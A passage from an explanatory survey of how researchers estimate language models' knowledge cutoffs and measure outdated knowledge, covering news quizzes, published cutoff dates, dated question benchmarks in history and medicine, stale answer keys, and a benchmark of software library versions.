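For GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published, knowledge of the news drops ten months before the official cutoff, and the cutoff the model gives when asked is two years earlier still. The two Gemma models have the same official cutoff, but the break comes four months earlier in the smaller one. Perplexity minima did not shift with model size in this way. A small model recalls fewer of the events that received little coverage, so its break probably reflects its capacity as well as the end of its data. The algorithm found no break for Qwen2.5-Omni, a model with seven billion weights, because the model scored close to zero throughout.

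Many models have two breaks. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these may reflect phases of training, with a full run up to the first date and lighter updates up to the second. That may be right for some models, but at least eleven models from nine companies, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, have their first break in the same eight days of February 2023. Nine companies seem unlikely to have ended a phase of training within days of each other, so a shared cause is more plausible, such as harder questions or less text from a common web source after that date. GPT-4o and Grok-4 show no break in that period, which would fit the harder questions if only the best-informed models could still answer them.

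Low scores can come from refusals or from wrong answers. Mistral Small refused nearly every question about 2025, and all 15 answers it attempted were wrong. PLLuM, a version of Mistral Small that researchers had trained further, answered more freely, and 7.9% of its answers to 252 questions from after its cutoff earned full marks through lucky guesses or grading errors. Both patterns produce a visible break in the scores. Refusals can make a model appear to know less than it does, as with Claude Sonnet 4, so the benchmark reports them separately.

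### Claude and GPT models in 2026

Quizzes can also be used to estimate the knowledge cutoffs of current commercial models. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) took events from Wikipedia's day-by-day lists, such as the one for the United States in 2025, and asked each model to pick what happened on a given day from eight options. Accuracy falls gradually around the cutoff, partly because a model can guess some events that happen shortly after its data ends, so Shankar uses the midpoint of the decline as the estimate.

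The midpoint for GPT-5.4 agreed with OpenAI's published cutoff date. The midpoints for the GPT-5.6 models fell around late February 2026. Those for the Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards clustered around late December 2025, which Shankar takes as a sign that these models share one pre-training run.

Shankar warns that all of these dates are estimates and that some of the speculation could be completely wrong, since the companies publish little to check it against. The inference about training runs assumes that a base model is finished soon after its data ends. If that is wrong, the dates could all be off. GPT-5.6 Luna appeared to have knowledge of the future because it made so many mistakes at its low reasoning setting that its curve had no clear drop.

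### Why the last months are thin

The months before a cutoff are thinly covered partly because people keep writing about an event for years afterward. Repeated web crawls add to the imbalance. If a developer trains on twelve monthly crawls, a page that was online before the first can appear in all twelve, while a page published in the last month can appear only once. Perfect deduplication would remove the extra copies, but the filters described above were far from perfect.

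Zhu and colleagues found a related bias towards the past in 30 open models. They used forecasting questions with known outcomes and compared each model's accuracy on questions that closed in the 20 months before its release with its accuracy on older ones. Where accuracy differed significantly, it was usually higher on the older questions, a pattern they call nostalgia bias. The opposite, neophilia bias, was rare. Accuracy declined gradually before release instead of dropping suddenly near the cutoff.

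Part of this result comes from treating a model's release date as its cutoff. Meta released Llama 2 ten months after its main training text ended, so about half of its 20 "recent" months came after that point. The older questions may also have been easier. The news scores and quizzes are better evidence that training data thins out in its final months, because researchers can see the decline month by month.

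### What developers publish

If coverage thins out towards the end, a single date can't describe it, and Anthropic has at times published both a reliable date and a training date. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* lists these pairs, among others:

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 months |
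| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | None |

The gap varies too much to correct a training date by subtracting a fixed number of months. It disappears with Opus 4.7 and is also zero for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Shankar wonders whether a new post-training technique is responsible. Anthropic may also have changed how it sets the reliable date, but it has published no explanation.

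Anthropic's pages don't always agree either. Its help page gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, but the table above lists that as the model's reliable cutoff. For Haiku 4.5, the same page gives the training cutoff. Anthropic's current *Models overview* shows one date, June 2026, for all four of the latest models and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for both kinds of cutoff. The Hub's entries for three of them, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, give neither cutoff.

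OpenAI and Google give one knowledge cutoff date per model. OpenAI gives an exact day for GPT-6 Astra but doesn't define what "knowledge cutoff" covers. In early 2026, Google's *Gemini models* page listed a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had last updated in November 2025. Even if that cutoff was accurate, the model's knowledge was already ten months out of date when Google updated it.

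The available dates for Claude Opus 5 differ by several months. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff, but its summary of the training data says it collected web pages from March 2024 to July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In Shankar's quiz, the model knew no more than earlier models with a January 2026 cutoff, and the same was true for software package versions. The later text may have entered only in small amounts during fine-tuning, or the quiz may have missed what the model learned from it. Someone who wants to find out whether Opus 5 knows about an event from March 2026 would do better to ask it about several events from that month than to rely on any of the three dates.

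## Testing a model with dated questions on history, general facts and medicine

Questions about news events show where a model's knowledge ends. They don't show how much of its earlier knowledge has become wrong, because their answers, such as the date an actor died, never change. To measure that, a tester needs questions whose answers do change and a record of when each answer was true.

### Grading every answer twice

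The test has five steps:

1. Collect facts with dated answer histories. Wikidata gives start and end dates for many offices, and medical societies publish successive editions of their guidelines. Add some historical facts that can't change, as a control.
2. Put the date of the test in each question, as in "Who governs Pennsylvania in December 2026?", so that only one answer is right.
3. Group the questions by domain and, within each domain, by volatility.
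4. Turn off web search, so that the answers come from the weights alone, and use the same wording for every model.
5. Grade each answer against two keys. One holds the answers that were true at the model's cutoff, and the other holds those that are true on the day of the test.

If C is the percentage of answers that match the cutoff key and T is the percentage that match today's key, then

ageing = C − T

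ignorance = 100 − C

The two add up to 100 − T, which is everything the model gets wrong today. The scores below are invented:

| Domain | Right by the cutoff key | Right by today's key | Ageing | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Office-holders | 85% | 65% | 20 points | 15 points |
| Software versions | 60% | 15% | 45 points | 40 points |

Against today's answer key alone, the model scores about the same on history and office-holders, but the reasons for its errors differ. The 30% of history answers it gets wrong were already wrong at the cutoff, so newer training data of the same kind won't correct them. On office-holders, 20 of the 35 missing points are answers that were right at the cutoff, and retraining to the same standard on current text would recover them. On software, the model has lost 45 of the 60 points it had at the cutoff. Retraining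 would only return it to 60%, because the other 40% of its answers were already wrong then.

Small tests can't reliably detect small differences between scores. With 100 questions in each group, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the model's true scores on history and office-holders could be the same.

The gap between the model's scores on the two keys is also a net figure. If 25 answers have gone out of date and 5 that were wrong at the cutoff have since become right, the gap is 20. An answer can become right because the model guessed the winner of an election or was fine-tuned on newer text. Reporting both counts is safer than reporting only the gap.

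The cutoff key must match the model's actual training cutoff. If the tester sets the date too late, the test counts the model as ignorant of changes it could not have learned. If the tester sets it too early, the model may know changes that the key lacks, and the gap shrinks or turns negative. Elbadry and colleagues used June 2024 for Qwen2.5, but Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, note that the model's official documentation gives no exact cutoff.

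### Five kinds of answer

Two-key grading counts refusals, invented names and answers that were already out of date at the model's cutoff as ignorance. Elbadry and colleagues separate these errors by comparing each answer with the fact's whole history. Their set has 3,511 questions on 1,342 facts from Wikidata, about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026. To keep the answers unambiguous, the set includes only years in which one person or organisation held the role throughout, so it leaves out years when the role changed hands.

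The table applies their five categories to the earlier example, in which A coached a team until 2020, B until 2023 and C since then, and someone asks about 2026. It also gives the number of answers in each category for two of their six models.

| Category | Example | Llama-2-7B, cutoff September 2022 | Gemma-2-9B, cutoff June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | Cutoff 2024, names C | 279 | 763 |
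| Anachronism | Cutoff 2024, names A or B | 130 | 545 |
| Stale recall | Cutoff 2022, names A | 190 | 71 |
| Obsolete-current | Cutoff 2022, names B | 165 | 56 |
| Confabulation | Cutoff 2022, names D, who never coached the team | 864 | 135 |
| Outside the five: other wrong answers where the fact had not drifted | Cutoff 2024, names D | 1,611 | 1,907 |
| Outside the five: right answers on drifted facts, refusals, unusable output | Cutoff 2022, names C | 272 | 34 |

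Under two-key grading, only the obsolete-current answers would count as ageing, because they were right at the training cutoff. Anachronisms and stale recalls are also outdated, but they were already wrong by then. Anachronisms made up 81% of Gemma-2-9B's outdated answers. When asked who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, Llama-2 named its former owner, Toshiba, instead of Sharp.

For all six models, wrong answers about facts that had not changed are the largest group, making up 46% to 76% of all answers. These models have only two to nine billion weights, and many of the questions concern obscure organisations, so the shares would be very different for a leading model in 2026. For models of this size, though, a test that counted every error as outdated knowledge would be wrong about most of the errors.

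A real coach can look invented because the records have gaps or because the matching program misses a variant spelling. In other cases, the model may have mixed up two organisations. Llama-2 named Bilić as the coach of NK Lokomotiva, a club in Zagreb, in 2026. Slaven Bilić never held that post, according to the timeline, but he once coached Lokomotiv Moscow.

Outdated and invented answers need different remedies. An outdated answer shows that the model has learned about the organisation and part of its history, so a current document, newer training data or sometimes just a date in the prompt can correct it. An operator can also predict which answers will be outdated from how often the fact changes and how much time has passed since the training cutoff, and check those first.

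A date in the prompt can't stop a model from inventing an answer about a club it knows nothing about, and newer training data helps only if it contains more about that club. A rule that checks only facts likely to change will miss invented answers about things that never change. The system has to look up obscure facts whatever their age, or decline to answer. Users can also correct an outdated answer more easily than an invented one. Someone who searches for a former governor will quickly find the successor, but searching for an invented name won't lead to the right one.

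### Changing and unchanging facts in five domains

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *CHROKNOWLEDGE*, tested eleven models on five domains to see whether this unevenness extends beyond office-holders. They tracked three of the domains year by year, covering American federal regulations and general facts from Wikidata from 2010 to 2023, and biomedical facts from a large medical vocabulary database from 2020 to 2024. In each, they matched facts that had changed during the period with a similar number that could have changed but had not. The other two domains, commonsense and mathematics, represented knowledge that doesn't depend on the date.

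Scores on commonsense and mathematics stayed steady. Scores in the other domains fell for the most recent years, and fell more steeply for facts that had changed. Biomedical scores varied less from year to year than scores on general facts. One would expect these differences, since knowledge in these domains changes at different rates.

Less expectedly, the models did worse on the facts that had not changed, though their scores on those facts were steadier. Park and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on a single point in time. Another possible explanation is that the changing facts were about more famous subjects and so were better covered. For example, a footballer who has moved clubs three times has probably had more written about him than one who stayed at a small club for a decade.

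Scores fell for later years when models had to write the answer themselves, but held up or rose when they could choose from four options or judge a statement true or false. A model can sometimes recognise an answer that it couldn't produce, or rule out the alternatives. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how outdated a model's knowledge is for someone who asks an open question.

Some of the answer keys may be wrong, because where a source had no entry for a year, Park and colleagues used the last known value. In their example, Cristiano Ronaldo is listed at Manchester United in 2009 and Real Madrid in 2018, so they fill in Manchester United for 2010 to 2017. Ronaldo moved to Madrid in the summer of 2009, so this key would mark Real Madrid, the correct answer, wrong for all eight years. A tester can avoid this error by using only facts with recorded start and end dates, as Elbadry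 and colleagues did.

### Medical advice before and after it changed

Medicine provides questions with a clear old answer and a clear new one, because official bodies sometimes withdraw or narrow advice that was once standard. Ahmed and colleagues call these cases reversals. One example is the routine use of beta-blockers after a heart attack in patients whose hearts still pump normally. They asked twelve models about 33 reversals that were settled years before the models' training and 87 recent ones, from around the end of training or later. The models answered without any documents, before a further test in which they read an outdated one. Seven of the twelve were:

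| Model | Settled reversals | Recent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 90% |

The twelve models scored 88% to 100% on settled reversals and 61% to 90% on recent ones. The gap was statistically significant for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. There were only 33 settled questions, so a model with a true accuracy of about 90% could still get a perfect score, and the gaps could be smaller than they look. DeepSeek-V3's cutoff is also uncertain because the researchers accessed the model through a general alias with no fixed version number, which a company can point at a newer model.

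The recent group mixes reversals from before and after each model's cutoff, so the gap reflects both ageing and thin training coverage of the months just before the cutoff. Comparing the date of each reversal with each model's cutoff would separate the two effects. An automatic judge sorted each answer into current, superseded or unclear, which is most of what two-key grading requires. The judge agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

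*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* (2025) tests models on one guideline, the Infectious Diseases Society of America's advice on treating COVID-19. It uses 363 generated multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 editions. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data ended before the newer edition, did much worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all scored over 90%. The paper attributes the gains to the period covered by the training data, not just to the size of the model.

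That conclusion is plausible, and finding the same pattern in two companies' models supports it. But the newer models are better at almost everything, and every question is about a recommendation that changed, so the test can't show how much they would have improved without newer data. Adding questions about unchanged recommendations would provide a control. In an invented example, an older model scores 50% on changed recommendations and 70% on unchanged ones, and a newer model scores 90% on both. The newer model has gained 40 points on the changed recommendations and 20 on the unchanged ones, so only about 20 of the 40 points would come from newer data.

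In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues collected successive editions of many medical guidelines from the same organisations and wrote 721 questions about the differences between editions. Each question has five options: the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible recommendations that match neither edition, and "I don't know".

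| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither edition | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 22.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |

The remaining answers were invalid. If a model picked at random among the wrong recommendations, a third of its picks would be outdated. Outdated recommendations made up 84% of GPT-5's wrong picks and 55% of those by Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model that often chose advice from neither edition.

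GPT-4o has the lowest score for current answers in the table because it often chose "I don't know". When it picked a recommendation, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. Counting refusals as errors would have made GPT-4o's knowledge look much worse than it was.

Accuracy fell gradually as the year of the current guideline got later, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest the reason is thin coverage of recent guidelines.

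### History that never changes but that models don't know

Historical facts rarely change, so the two scores in a two-key test would be almost identical. Both can still be low, because the model may not have learned the facts.

In 2024 Hauser and colleagues built a test called HiST-LLM from Seshat, a databank in which scholars record features of past societies. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that the test covers 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Google scored between 33.6% and 46%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The models are now old, but their low scores can't be due to outdated knowledge. Scores also varied considerably by region and period. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which introduces a test based on Polish school-leaving exams, cites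 a later benchmark in which models did worse on the history of places outside the English-speaking world, including France.

Newer models still struggle with specialist questions. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), historians wrote 400 questions about China's imperial civil service examinations, with about 27 marking criteria for each. On the questions that asked models to explain terms, state facts or reason about evidence, the best of 18 models, Qwen3-235B, scored 28 out of 100. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored 14 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.

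A short, correct answer may meet only a few of the 27 criteria, so these scores don't mean that 72% or more of the answers were wrong. A different style of prompt doubled Claude's score to 26 and raised Kimi K2's from 23 to 36, so the test also measures how fully a model answers. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, and a version of the same model came second, which could reflect the judge's bias toward its own style. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took the test. The best models were competitive with them on reasoning and essay writing, but on defining terms and stating facts, the models were far behind historians who could consult books, which suggests that the models do lack some facts.

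*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives each question a "first answerable date", the month in which the answer first became public. Its 6,000 questions cover six fields, including the humanities, and fewer than 2% of them became answerable only in 2025. The most accurate models tested, Grok 4 and GPT-5, answered 39% correctly. Few of their errors can therefore have come from answers that became public too late for them to learn. The questions were deliberately hard, so 39% is a poor guide to the models' accuracy in everyday use.

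Coverage in the training text probably explains much of this. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of research on rare knowledge, describes a "Forgotten Past" of historical facts that people seldom discuss online. Training adjusts a model's weights many times for a fact that appears often in the text but only a few times for a rare one, which later training can overwrite. According to the review, the problem is worse for places whose archives were digitised late or only in part.

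This seems to conflict with the nostalgia bias that Zhu and colleagues found, where models did better on older forecasting questions than on recent ones. But those questions were only a few years old, and people had written a lot about the events in the meantime. An event from 2015 has thousands of web pages about it, while a provincial rebellion from 1815 may have three. It therefore makes more sense to group history questions by region, language and how much people have written about the subject than by volatility.

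### Difficulty, fame and the wording of dates

A comparison between old and new facts is fair only if the questions are otherwise alike. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their settled and recent questions differ, so part of the gap in results may come from a difference in difficulty. Medical reversals that were settled long ago have had years to enter textbooks and exams, and the advice they introduced may also be simpler to state.

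A better design uses one kind of question. A tester could ask a model for the governor of every American state, then compare the states whose governor changed after the cutoff with those whose governor did not. The questions have the same form and the offices are similarly prominent, so most of the difference between the groups would come from drift. The same approach works for football coaches or company chairs if the organisations are similarly famous. Comparing American governors with coaches in the Croatian league would mainly measure how much people write about each.

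Models don't always follow the date in a question. When Guan and colleagues changed the year in their questions to refer to an older edition of the guideline, accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of its level for the current edition. The models may have forgotten the older advice, as the paper suggests, or they may have picked the current recommendation regardless of the year in the question. A tester would need to ask about the old edition in another way to tell which happened.

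The same researchers tested how consistently models date a change. They took guidelines with exactly two editions, wrote a statement from each edition, and asked the model whether it agreed with each statement as of every year from 2000 to 2026. A model that knew both editions should switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, which is consistent with 2 out of 55. In 78% of cases, its answers followed none of the patterns the researchers had defined.

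That result probably exaggerates the problem. Each case requires answers to 54 yes-or-no questions, so a few stray answers may be enough to break the pattern. To match the ideal pattern, a model must also accept the old statement for every year back to 2000, including years before the older edition existed. Still, a model that can't place a change in the right year is hard to test with dates, and one question per fact is too few.

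Asking in several ways can recover more knowledge. When Park and colleagues led models step by step through the years around the target date, the share of facts the models recalled reliably rose by 11.5% in the biomedical domain and 2.8% in the general one. Most of the gain came from facts that hadn't changed. Questions can also be ambiguous without a date. Many cases fitted the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so Jackson and colleagues rewrote it to ask about a Privy Council case from 2020.

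The dates in test questions need checking. Gao and colleagues give a sample question that places an exam in "the 46th year of Qianlong (1749)". The Qianlong era began in 1736, so its 46th year was 1781. A model that detected the conflict would have to guess the intended year.

### Answer keys that go out of date

A test written in 2019 usually keeps its 2019 answers. If the answer to a question has since changed, a newer model that gives the current answer is marked wrong. Two-key grading then fails, because the answers the tester treats as current are from an earlier year.

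Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this in five widely used tests. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, searched Wikipedia and the web for the current answers, and compared these with the keys in July 2025. They also counted how often a model gave the current answer and the key marked it wrong. Of the eight models they tested, GPT-4o mini lost the most this way on every test except SelfAware, where Qwen2.5-14B lost slightly more. The figures for GPT-4o mini were:

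| Test | Released | Changeable questions with an outdated key | Current answers from GPT-4o mini that the key marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

Both percentages are shares of the changeable questions only. Zhang and Choi found that such questions made up at least 10% of each collection they examined. If they make up 10% of Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini would lose about 2.4 points on the whole test, enough to change the order of two closely matched models. The unfairness also grows as models improve, because the answers of a model that has more up-to-date knowledge differ from an old answer key more often.

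The figures are rough. When people checked 105 of the retrieved answers, they found that the evidence did not support about 10% of them, and some of these errors will have counted as outdated keys. The 64% rate for BoolQ looks especially doubtful, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and even random answers would disagree with the key only about half the time. The correct answers may have been unusually likely to change, or the program may have counted differences in format as changes.

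A test's age alone doesn't predict how outdated its answer key is. Jiang and colleagues say newer tests have drifted less, but Natural Questions, from 2019, has the lowest rate of outdated answers of the five. The kinds of question in a test probably matter as much as its age. Like TriviaQA, SelfAware already contained an outdated answer when it was released. It gives China as the most populous country, but the United Nations had estimated that India would overtake China in April 2023, before the test came out.

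Some questions have more than one defensible answer at the same date. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search web pages for rare facts on which sources disagree, and kept 1,094 questions for which independent sources supported both accounts. Reference works differ, for example, on whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Without documents, the three strongest of 32 models gave at least one of the accounts on about 97% of the questions, but the best gave both on only 52%. A tester whose answer key listed only one of the two birth dates would mark the other wrong and count it as ignorance.

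To keep an answer key usable, the tester should store each answer with its source and the dates between which it was true. A program can then build the key for any cutoff and test date. When a fact changes, the tester adds a line to the record without overwriting the old answer. Ahmed and colleagues keep numbered versions of their questions for the same reason. When medical guidance changes again, they add the new source and its date to a later version, and anyone can still reproduce a score from the earlier version.

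## Testing whether a model knows each version of a software library

A date is enough to settle who was governor of Pennsylvania, but not how a software library works, because people use many versions of a library on the same day. One team may run pandas 1.5 while another runs pandas 2.2, and a function call that works for the first can fail for the second. The right answer depends on the version installed in the project, so the newest answer may be wrong.

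In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini for a chart made with version 0.13.0 of Seaborn, a Python plotting library. The model used an argument called `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. This is an anachronistic call, code that is valid for some version of a library but not the one in use. An anachronistic call can also be too new. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that models sometimes suggest functions of Next.js, the company's web framework, that a project's older version doesn't have.

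A tester therefore needs a separate set of correct answers for each version. *LibEvoBench* bases its choice of versions on about 70,000 files in which public projects list the packages they need. Many of these projects were well behind the latest release. The benchmark covers the most requested versions of three Python libraries for numerical work: ten of PyTorch, ten of NumPy and nine of SciPy. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) treats a separate question as coming first: which version a model would pick for a new project.

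### Recording what each version contains

For each of the 29 versions, the researchers combined the library's official documentation index with the output of a program that installs the version and lists every function in it with its signature (the names, order and default values of its arguments). A function counts as present only if both records include it. Neither record is enough alone. For example, `torch.Size` had been part of PyTorch since its earliest releases but was missing from the documentation until July 2024. The researchers left 3.4% of the entries blank because the two records disagreed.

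An invented image library shows what the resulting table looks like:

| Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load(path)` | `load(path)` | `load(path)` | Stable |
| `resize(image, size)` | `resize(image, size)` | `resize(image, size, mode)` | Evolving |
| Absent | `crop(image, box)` | `crop(image, box)` | Evolving |
| `flip(image)` | `flip(image)` | Absent | Evolving |

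Stable interfaces keep the same signature in every version covered, while evolving interfaces change when a release adds, removes or alters them. Between 33% and 71% of the functions are evolving, depending on the library. A call to `crop` is too new for a project on version 1.0, and a call to `flip` is too old for a project on version 2.0.

The table records only signatures, so a function that keeps its arguments but starts to return different results still counts as stable. A function that disappears from the documentation counts as removed even if it still runs, so the benchmark can mark working code as anachronistic.

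### Three tasks and four levels of context

About 124,000 questions test a model's knowledge in three ways:

- **Completing a call.** The model fills a gap in real code from a project that names its exact library version.
- **Naming a function.** The model sees the start of the function's path and a description with the name removed. For `scipy.fft.___` and "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform", the answer is `ifht`.
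- **Recalling a signature.** The model sees a function's name and a version, and has to list the arguments.

The first task has four levels of context:

| Level | What the model sees | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The code alone | The function |
| L1 | The code and a description of the function without its name | The function |
| L2 | The same, plus the library version | The function |
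| L3 | The code, the function's name and the version | The arguments |

Unlike a function name, a list of arguments can be partly right, so the signature task scores it with F1, which combines precision and recall. For example, `LinearReLU` in PyTorch 2.3 takes `in_features`, `out_features`, `bias` and `qconfig`. A model that lists only the first three has a recall of 75%, because it finds three of the four arguments, and a precision of 100%, because it adds no wrong ones. Its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75 = 0.86. At L3, only recall counts.

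### The composite score

The benchmark's composite score is the Software Evolution Understanding Score, or SEUS. For one library and one task, let S be the model's score on stable functions in a given version and E its score on evolving ones. The two combine into a balanced score for that version:

B = 2 × S × E / (S + E)

SEUS = average of B over versions − 0.5 × standard deviation of E over versions − 0.5 × A

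A is the percentage of anachronistic answers among all answers on evolving functions. The final figure is the average of A over all library-task pairs.

B is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs. Scores of 100 and 20 have an ordinary average of 60 but a harmonic mean of 33, so a model can't make up for a low score on evolving functions with a high score on stable ones. The first penalty lowers the score of a model that knows some versions much better than others. The second penalty separates a model that confuses versions from one that doesn't know the function.

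Suppose that two models both score 90 on stable functions in three versions, and that 4% of their answers on evolving functions are anachronistic:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving functions, by version | 90, 75, 60 | 75, 75, 75 |
| Balanced score, by version | 90.0, 81.8, 72.0 | 81.8, 81.8, 81.8 |
| Average balanced score | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Penalty for variation | 6.1 | 0 |
| Penalty for anachronistic answers | 2 | 2 |
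| SEUS | About 73 | About 80 |

Both models average 75 on evolving functions, and nearly all of the difference between their final scores comes from the first penalty.

These refinements matter less in the results. For GPT-5.4, the harmonic mean of the two overall scores is only 0.1 points below their ordinary average. Varying the weight of each penalty between 0 and 1 barely changed the ranking of the models. SEUS therefore mostly reflects how much a model knows overall, and the gap between the stable and evolving scores is a better measure of how unevenly its knowledge has aged.

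### What the models got wrong

The researchers tested 13 models without tools or extended reasoning. Eight of them were:

| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 70.7 |
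| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 52.6 |

The gap widens towards recent versions because only the scores on evolving functions fall. On PyTorch, it grew from 7.5 to 24.8 points for GPT-5.1 and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When these models could reason before answering, it still grew by 16.5 and 6.2 points respectively.

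The three Qwen models have 35, 122 and 397 billion weights and learned from the same data. The larger models score higher, but the scores of all three decline almost in parallel. Model size didn't change the effective cutoff in the Wikipedia test by Cheng and colleagues either.

In the first task, adding the description of the function (L1) raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the version as well (L2) didn't measurably raise it further. The researchers call the description "documentation", but it doesn't contain the function's name, its arguments or what changed between versions. It indicates which function the programmer wanted, which may be unclear from the code alone, so the gain doesn't show that documentation corrects outdated knowledge.

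Naming the version can only help when the answer depends on it. In this task, stable functions outnumber evolving ones by about five to one, so most answers are the same in every version. Even on evolving PyTorch functions, the models made little use of the version. Naming it changed accuracy by +1.2 points for GPT-5.1, +1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and −0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With reasoning, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points respectively.

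### Whether the cutoff explains the decline

The researchers also tested whether scores fall on recent releases only because those releases are close to each model's cutoff. They sorted the 29 versions by how long before or after the cutoff they appeared. Scores dropped 4.8 points across releases from before the cutoff, which suggests that closeness is not the only cause. Scores on evolving functions also fell towards the newest versions for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs come after every version in the benchmark. The researchers argue that closeness to the cutoff would have lowered scores on stable functions too. They describe the decline as structural and attribute it to how much code people had written for each version by the time of training.

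The stable functions are a weak control. Their signatures are the same in every version, so their scores would stay flat even if the model had seen no code for the newest one. The three models with later cutoffs are better evidence, because they show that the decline occurs even when the model could have seen every release. But the amount of code written for a version by the cutoff depends on how long the version had been out.

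Calling the decline "structural" also seems too strong, since it shrinks in newer models. On PyTorch, the gap widened by 17.3 points for GPT-5.1, 12.7 for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one of the three whose cutoff comes after the newest version's release. Newer training data probably helped, although Sonnet 4.6 may also be better in other ways. The decline does look structural in a narrower sense, because a larger model trained on the same data still shows it.

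The types of error give some evidence of whether models confuse old and new versions or have seen too little of the new ones. The table shows the answers on evolving PyTorch functions as percentages. A few answers in the naming task were unusable.

| Task and model | Right | Real function, but the wrong one | Valid in another version | Not in any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, GPT-5.1 | 54.8 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 34.2 |
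| Naming, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.8 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| Arguments, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | – | 12.2 | 26.3 |
| Arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3 | – | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The researchers conclude that the decline comes more from confusion between versions than from invention. For function names, these figures suggest the opposite. When GPT-5.1 got a name wrong, it usually gave one that had never existed, which suggests that it had seen too little about the function. Some confusion may be hidden in the second column, because an older function that still works counts as real. Confusion between versions plays a larger part in the arguments. Some arguments in the last column may be valid, since a function can accept arguments that its signature doesn't list.

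*LibEvoBench* reports one combined score for evolving functions, but it has the records needed to score changed and newly added functions separately. Separate scores would show more clearly why a model makes errors. When a release changes a function, the model may confuse the old signature with the new one. A newly added function has no old signature, so errors on it suggest that the model had too little training data about it.

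### What other benchmarks add

*GitChameleon 2.0* tests models on 328 Python problems from 26 libraries and checks the answers by running the code. Each problem specifies a library version released between 2014 and 2023, early enough that most of the models could have seen it in training. The strongest models solved only 48% to 51% of the problems, which supports the finding that models struggle to write code for a particular version even when that version is in their training data. Problems about newly added features were the hardest, with 25% to 50% solved, which fits the explanation that models have seen too few examples of them. But the set has no problems about unchanged functions, so we can't tell how many of the failures had nothing to do with versions.

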